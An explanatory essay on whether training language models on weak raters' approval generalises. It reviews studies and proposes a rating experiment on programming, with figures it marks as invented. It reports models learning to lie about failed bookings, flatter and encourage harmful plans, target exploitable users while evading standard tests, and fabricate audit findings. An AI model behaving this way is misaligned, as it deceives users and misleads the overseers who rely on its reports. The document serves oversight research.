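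Micah Carroll later helped write the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment. In this earlier work, he and his colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each of several rounds, the researchers had the Llama model hold conversations, then trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics.

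Within a few rounds, the policy learned to give harmful answers that earned better ratings. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs and agreed with extreme political opinions. The booking task comes closest to a test with known answers, because the booking either went through or didn't. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give poor ratings when the policy admitted the failure, so it learned instead to claim success or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

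The researchers then made only some users easy to exploit. Even when just 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems were exploitable, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average scores can easily miss this. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

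Two remedies had limited success. The researchers mixed in safety training data, which made up as much as 75% of the total in some runs. In the conversations about personal problems, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the policy's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. On the booking task, the policy then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

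All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad behaviour. They concede that the setup for decisions about risky behaviour was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Their exact share matters less because the policy learned the bad behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it.

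A few months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because of a related fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before release, its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh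 the testers' impressions against the good evaluation results and user feedback. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This case shows that approval from real users can rise while a model gets worse in ways its developer didn't intend. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't test whether users failed to recognise wrong answers. Many might have agreed that flattery was bad for them if asked. An experiment on user ratings therefore needs a second measure, such as asking the same users weeks later whether they regret following the advice.

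### From a small gap to a very large one

Even a perfect experiment on today's models tests only a modest competence gap, so applying its results to an AI that far exceeds every expert requires a large inference.

One way to bridge this gap is to measure a trend and extend it. This has worked before: Gao and colleagues' formula for the results of picking the best of up to 1,000 answers also predicted the results for 60,000. The four stages of o3 also support this approach, because the model's tendency to side with its grader on coding style grew over the run and researchers could have noticed it before the end. Apollo Research has reorganised its work to give priority to studying how trends such as longer-horizon training shape behaviour. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that evaluations of current models can't show what the next generation will do.

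The case against extrapolation is that a gradual change in conditions can produce a sudden change in behaviour. The earlier example of polished wrong answers shows how. Raters accept 90% of honest successes, 20% of honest failures, and 60% of wrong answers that the policy has polished to look right. As tasks get harder, honest attempts succeed less often:

| Honest attempts that succeed | Approval for honest attempts | Advantage over polished wrong answers |
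|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | +23 points |
| 80% | 76% | +16 points |
| 70% | 69% | +9 points |
| 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| 50% | 55% | −5 points |

A policy that settles on whichever approach earns more would stay honest in the first four tests and switch in the fifth. Its behaviour alone would look reassuring until then, but researchers who also recorded honesty's reward advantage would see it shrink by 7 points each time and could predict the switch. To extrapolate, researchers should therefore track how much reward each strategy would earn, including strategies the policy doesn't yet use.

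Tests with known answers can't rule out failures that depend on an ability no model has yet, no matter how many good results they produce today. The larger the jump in capability, the more such abilities might appear.

Leike's plan to have each model help with the next could replace one large jump with a series of small gaps like those in experiments, but errors can build up along the way. If each step preserved 99% of the quality of oversight, about 90% would remain after ten steps. If each preserved 95%, only about 60% would. Real chains could do better, because a more capable overseer may repair earlier mistakes. They could also do much worse, because a single overseer that misleads people could corrupt every later step.

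*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that models can learn this kind of work, and that practice can make up for some of a less capable model's disadvantage. The researchers trained Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviours planted in those models' instructions. After training, Haiku matched the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 on a combined auditing score.

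In their first two attempts, the researchers scored investigations one at a time, and the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. It worked better to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model. The researchers also had to include models with nothing planted in them, so that the auditor learned not to raise false alarms. This required knowing which models had hidden problems, which developers auditing a new generation of AI won't know in advance.

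The idea of a chain makes experiments with small gaps more useful, because researchers can test each step. They would have to repeat the tests with every generation, on tasks whose answers they can still establish independently of the models involved. They would also have to test the overseer's motives, because an overseer that reports whatever its own grader rewards could pass every check with a known answer and still give unreliable reports on the next model.

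## A full experiment and the verdict each outcome would support

Most parts of a decisive experiment already exist in separate published studies. Wen and colleagues used human raters but didn't vary the size of the policy. Kenton and colleagues compared a weak judge, a critic and ground-truth training, but with one starting policy and only AI judges. The proposed design below combines these parts. Nobody has run it, and the figures for its policies and raters are invented.

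The task is to write programs that solve contest problems published after the models' training data ends. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The policy always receives the whole problem and has room to write a complete program, so it can find the answer even when its raters can't check it. Neither team in the QuALITY dispute tested that case.

### The arms and the grid

| Arm | Source of the reward | Purpose |
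|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | None | Gives starting values for correctness and for raters' errors |
| Weak raters | People who have taken one programming course | Shows what a policy learns from people who can't judge its work |
| Competent raters | Experienced contest programmers | Shows whether a failure comes from weak raters or from any training on approval |
| Weak raters with a critic | The same beginners, who also read an AI critique | Shows whether help repairs the failure |
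| Ground-truth training | Hidden tests | Shows what the policy could have learned |
| Coin-flip training | Random rewards | Shows how much the policy improves without any information |

Computer science students form a third group of raters, with intermediate skill. All raters have ten minutes per program and can run it, so the groups differ only in skill.

The experiment needs several policy sizes because the evidence about the effect of size is conflicting. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality, but its quality began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found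 no such effect of size among policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It examined the criteria for which a weak judge began to give credit during training. A stronger panel of models rejected some of these, and the share it rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. Both studies used other models to measure true quality.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examines whether a judge's own ability matters more than its distance from the policy's ability. Its experiments cover two policy sizes, too few to exclude a sudden change at some higher level. Crossing three policy sizes with three rater strengths would help to answer the question. In this invented grid, each number is the share of problems the policy solves after ground-truth training minus the share the raters solve unaided:

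| | Beginners (solve 20%) | Students (solve 50%) | Contest programmers (solve 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy (solves 50%) | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Medium policy (solves 65%) | 45 | 15 | −15 |
| Large policy (solves 80%) | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The small policy with beginners and the large policy with students have the same 30-point gap. If the size of the gap determines what goes wrong, these two combinations should fail in similar ways. If the raters' ability determines it, the small policy with beginners should fail much like the other two policies that beginners rated.

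Each policy size needs six kinds of training: three with unaided raters, one with a critic, one with the hidden tests and one with random rewards. Each of the 18 combinations of policy size and training also needs repeated runs, because results vary by chance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed. If half of all runs fail, the chance of seeing no failure is 50% with one run but only 3% with five. Five runs per combination makes 90 runs. At three days each, as for the corrected reading runs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they would take 270 days on one eight-processor machine.

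Human ratings would take more time. Collecting 6,000 verdicts to train one reward model takes 1,000 hours, so the nine unaided combinations and the three with a critic would take 12,000 hours. A version that needs less human time uses AI judges throughout the grid, each calibrated to accept the same shares of correct and wrong programs as one of the human groups. People then supply training ratings only at the grid's four corners, which takes 4,000 hours.

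### Rules to fix before training

The group should publish its measures, stopping rule and validity checks before the first run, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.

The experiment measures correctness, approval, the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs ($t$ and $f$), and the performance gap recovered. A panel of beginners who supplied no training ratings judges programs from every arm in random order. Using one panel keeps $f$ comparable between policies that learned from different raters. The main comparison is the panel's $f$ for the large policy before and after training on beginners' ratings.

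Each run should continue until approval stops rising, then for at least as many steps again, with a minimum of 1,000, because some failures appear late. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge's scores diverged from the truth at about step 450, and a study in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in their judges. Stopping every run at the same early step would also make weak raters look worse than they are. In the simplest theory of random errors, learning speed is proportional to $t-f$, so a policy trained with raters whose $t-f$ is 0.2 needs four times as many steps as one trained with raters whose $t-f$ is 0.8.

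The group should report both the best and the final version of each policy, but base its verdict on the final one, because developers without an answer key couldn't identify the best.

Three checks determine whether the results mean anything:

1. Ground-truth training must raise correctness by at least 10 points at every policy size.
2. On the untrained policy's programs, $t-f$ must exceed zero by more than the margin of error for every group of raters.
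3. Coin-flip training must produce little or no improvement.

A policy's starting score can't replace the first check. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two saved versions of the open model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training on correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

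Passing the second check shows only that the raters provide some information about correctness, which may not be enough to improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with an accuracy of at least 92% improved it.

The third check is necessary because random rewards can produce large gains. In one experiment, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. By the usual formula, random rewards recovered 74% of the performance gap. One possible reason is that the model had memorised some of the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), even rewards for a wrong answer improved the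 Qwen model, but Llama gained little or got worse.

New problems reduce this risk but don't remove it. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems and replaced the training questions with random text, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5%. The researchers think that such training can bring out abilities a model already has. If coin flips do help, the group should subtract their effect:

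$$\text{adjusted gap recovered} = \frac{c_{\text{raters}} - c_{\text{coin}}}{c_{\text{truth}} - c_{\text{coin}}}$$

For example, suppose correctness is 40% before training, 50% after coin-flip training, 60% after training on ratings and 80% after ground-truth training. Training on ratings achieves 50% of the ground-truth gain by the ordinary measure, which counts gains from the 40% before training, and 33% by the adjusted measure, which counts them from the 50% after coin-flip training.

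The group should also test the untrained policy in several formats and use the best one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the standard chat format lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models, so some of the apparent improvement after training may only reflect a poor format at the start.

### How many programs people must judge

Suppose beginners accept 40% of wrong programs before training, and the group wants to detect a rise to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of wrong programs needed from each policy is

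$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.4(1-0.4)+0.5(1-0.5)\,]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. If half of a policy's programs are wrong, raters have to judge about 770 programs to cover 385 wrong ones. At ten minutes each, that takes 128 hours per arm. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take about four times as many programs.

At the four corners of the grid, the panel must judge programs from eight policies: four trained on ratings, two trained on the hidden tests and two untrained. The judging takes about 1,030 hours, nearly seven times as long as the human study by Wen and colleagues. If the group instead tested all nine combinations separately, it would have up to a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the nine tests avoids this but raises the requirement from 385 wrong programs to about 640. Naming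 one main comparison in advance keeps the requirement at 385.

The formula assumes that every verdict is independent, but verdicts by the same person aren't. A lenient rater accepts too many programs each time, so her twentieth verdict adds less information than a new person's first. If different people judge the two policies, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of wrong programs each person judges and $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.05$, the group needs about 750 wrong programs from each policy instead of 385. With ten per person, it needs about 560. Hiring more people is therefore better than asking each person for more verdicts.

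Questions about the same passage can be related too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the true margin of error on a reading test with many questions per passage was about three times what the simple formula gave. If the experiment uses stories, it should therefore have many stories with few questions each.

Pairing, by contrast, reduces the sample needed. Mistakes on some problems are easy to miss whichever policy makes them, and Miller recommends comparing two models question by question to remove this shared variation. If verdicts on wrong programs for the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, about 270 pairs are enough. The group needs a larger pool of problems to find 270 that the policy gets wrong both before and after training, but the hidden tests can identify them without taking any of the raters' time.

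Having the same people judge both policies also helps, because a rater's general leniency then affects both rates equally. People may still differ in how easily the trained policy fools them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) accounts for this by simulation. It uses existing ratings to estimate how much raters and items differ and how much the effect varies among them, then simulates 200 experiments of a given size and counts how many detect the effect. Here, the estimates would come from the calibration ratings collected before training.

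Finally, if all 385 wrong programs come from one training run, the result applies only to that run. Taking 77 from each of five runs requires no more programs and shows whether the effect recurs.

### What each outcome would mean

The first three rows below concern correctness, and the next two concern the false positive rate. An experiment can produce one result of each kind, such as shrinking gains and more convincing errors.

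| Outcome | Gains support | Loses support | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness tracks ground-truth training at every gap | Generalisation | Stall and falling correctness | Memorised problems, or raters who weren't really weak |
| Gains shrink as the gap widens but stay positive | Generalisation, at a discount | Falling correctness, for the gaps tested | Too little training or too few ratings |
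| Correctness peaks and falls, sooner at wider gaps | Falling correctness | Generalisation | One judge's peculiar weakness, or too few training problems |
| False positives rise under weak raters only | More convincing errors as a result of weak ratings | The hope that policies ignore raters' mistakes | Training that removes only obvious errors |
| False positives rise under all raters | More convincing errors from training on approval | The hope that competent raters prevent them | Subtler errors from a more able policy, or a faulty answer key |
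| Nothing moves | Stall, if the checks succeed | Usefulness, if competent raters don't help either | A policy that can't learn, uninformative raters or too small a sample |

The group also has to define these outcomes in numbers. Reasonable thresholds would be an adjusted gap recovered of at least 80% for "tracks", a final score at least 5 points below the peak for "falls", and an increase of at least 10 points for "false positives rise".

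If the model trained on human feedback stays about as correct as the one trained on ground truth, even with a skill gap of 60 points, that would be the best evidence yet for optimism about generalisation. Another explanation could be that the gap narrowed during the experiment, because beginners who judge programs for months learn to program. The group should test the raters' unaided skill again at the end and replace anyone who has improved too much.

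Shrinking gains are harder to interpret. Egashira and colleagues distinguish a delay, where the policy eventually reaches the level it would reach with a perfect checker, from a plateau, where it stays below that level. In one of their runs, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly all answers earned the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from. A plateau with $f$ near 100% therefore suggests that the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in its raters, while correctness that is still rising slowly suggests a delay.

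Raters may also hold a policy back by rejecting good work. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own attempt at the answer. The group should therefore report $t$ separately for easy and hard problems. If $t$ is much lower on the hard problems, weak raters are discouraging correct solutions to them, even if they don't accept persuasive wrong ones.

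An earlier fall in correctness at wider gaps would be the clearest evidence for the pessimists, but one odd judge could produce it. Each level of rater strength should therefore include at least two judges from different model families, and the fall should appear with each. The number of training problems must also be the same throughout the grid, because when Kenton and colleagues trained on 20% of their problems, all of training sped up, including the exploitation of the judge.

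If false positives rise only under weak raters, the policy may just have stopped making obvious mistakes. This could also explain the programming result that Wen and colleagues reported. The group can check this by looking only at wrong programs that pass a few simple tests. If beginners accept more of these after the policy is trained than before, the remaining errors have become more convincing.

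When false positives rise under all raters, the policy trained on the hidden tests is the necessary comparison, because no rater's approval influenced it. Suppose the panel's $f$ is 40% before training, 48% after training on the hidden tests, 55% after training on competent raters' verdicts and 62% after training on beginners' verdicts. Greater ability could then explain about 8 points of the 22-point rise with beginners. Training on approval adds 7 points even with competent raters, and the beginners' weakness adds another 7. This split is approximate, because the policy trained on the hidden tests will probably be the most able of the three and make the subtlest errors. If $f$ rises just as much after training on the hidden tests as after training on ratings, the experiment offers no evidence that approval made the errors more convincing.

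If correctness doesn't change under weak raters, the result shows a real failure to improve only when ground-truth training works and the raters beat chance. Concluding that the false positive rate hasn't changed also requires a large enough sample. With only 100 wrong programs from each policy, the experiment would miss a real 10-point rise about 70% of the time.
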